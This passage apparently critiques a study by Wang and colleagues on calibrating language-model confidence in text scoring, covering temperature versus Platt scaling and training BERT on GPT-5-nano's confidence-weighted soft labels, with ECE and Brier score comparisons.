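Adjusting the scores afterwards helped. Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling to Platt scaling because it keeps more variation between items, but this choice is doubtful because Platt scaling had a lower ECE and a lower Brier score for every model. Stated confidence was often 40 to 50 points too high, so many models were probably right less than half the time, but temperature scaling cannot lower a stated 90% below 50%. Most of its Brier scores were close to 0.25, the score for always answering 50%.

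The researchers also used GPT-5-nano's confidence to train BERT. If GPT-5-nano gave a text a score with 80% confidence, BERT's training target put 0.80 on that score and divided the remaining 0.20 equally among the other scores. Across nine datasets, average ECE fell from 0.403 for GPT-5-nano's confidence to 0.228 for BERT's, and the average Brier score fell from 0.376 to 0.248.

These targets are a form of label smoothing whose strength varies between items. They give a distant score the same probability as a neighbouring one, which is unlikely to match how people disagree. Wang and colleagues didn't train BERT on GPT-5-nano's scores with hard labels or uniform smoothing, so some of the improvement may come from replacing GPT-5-nano's stated confidence with a classifier's probabilities rather than from the training targets. The average Brier score of 0.248 is again almost exactly what a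 constant answer of 50% would get, so BERT's confidence was still of little use for deciding which individual scores to trust.
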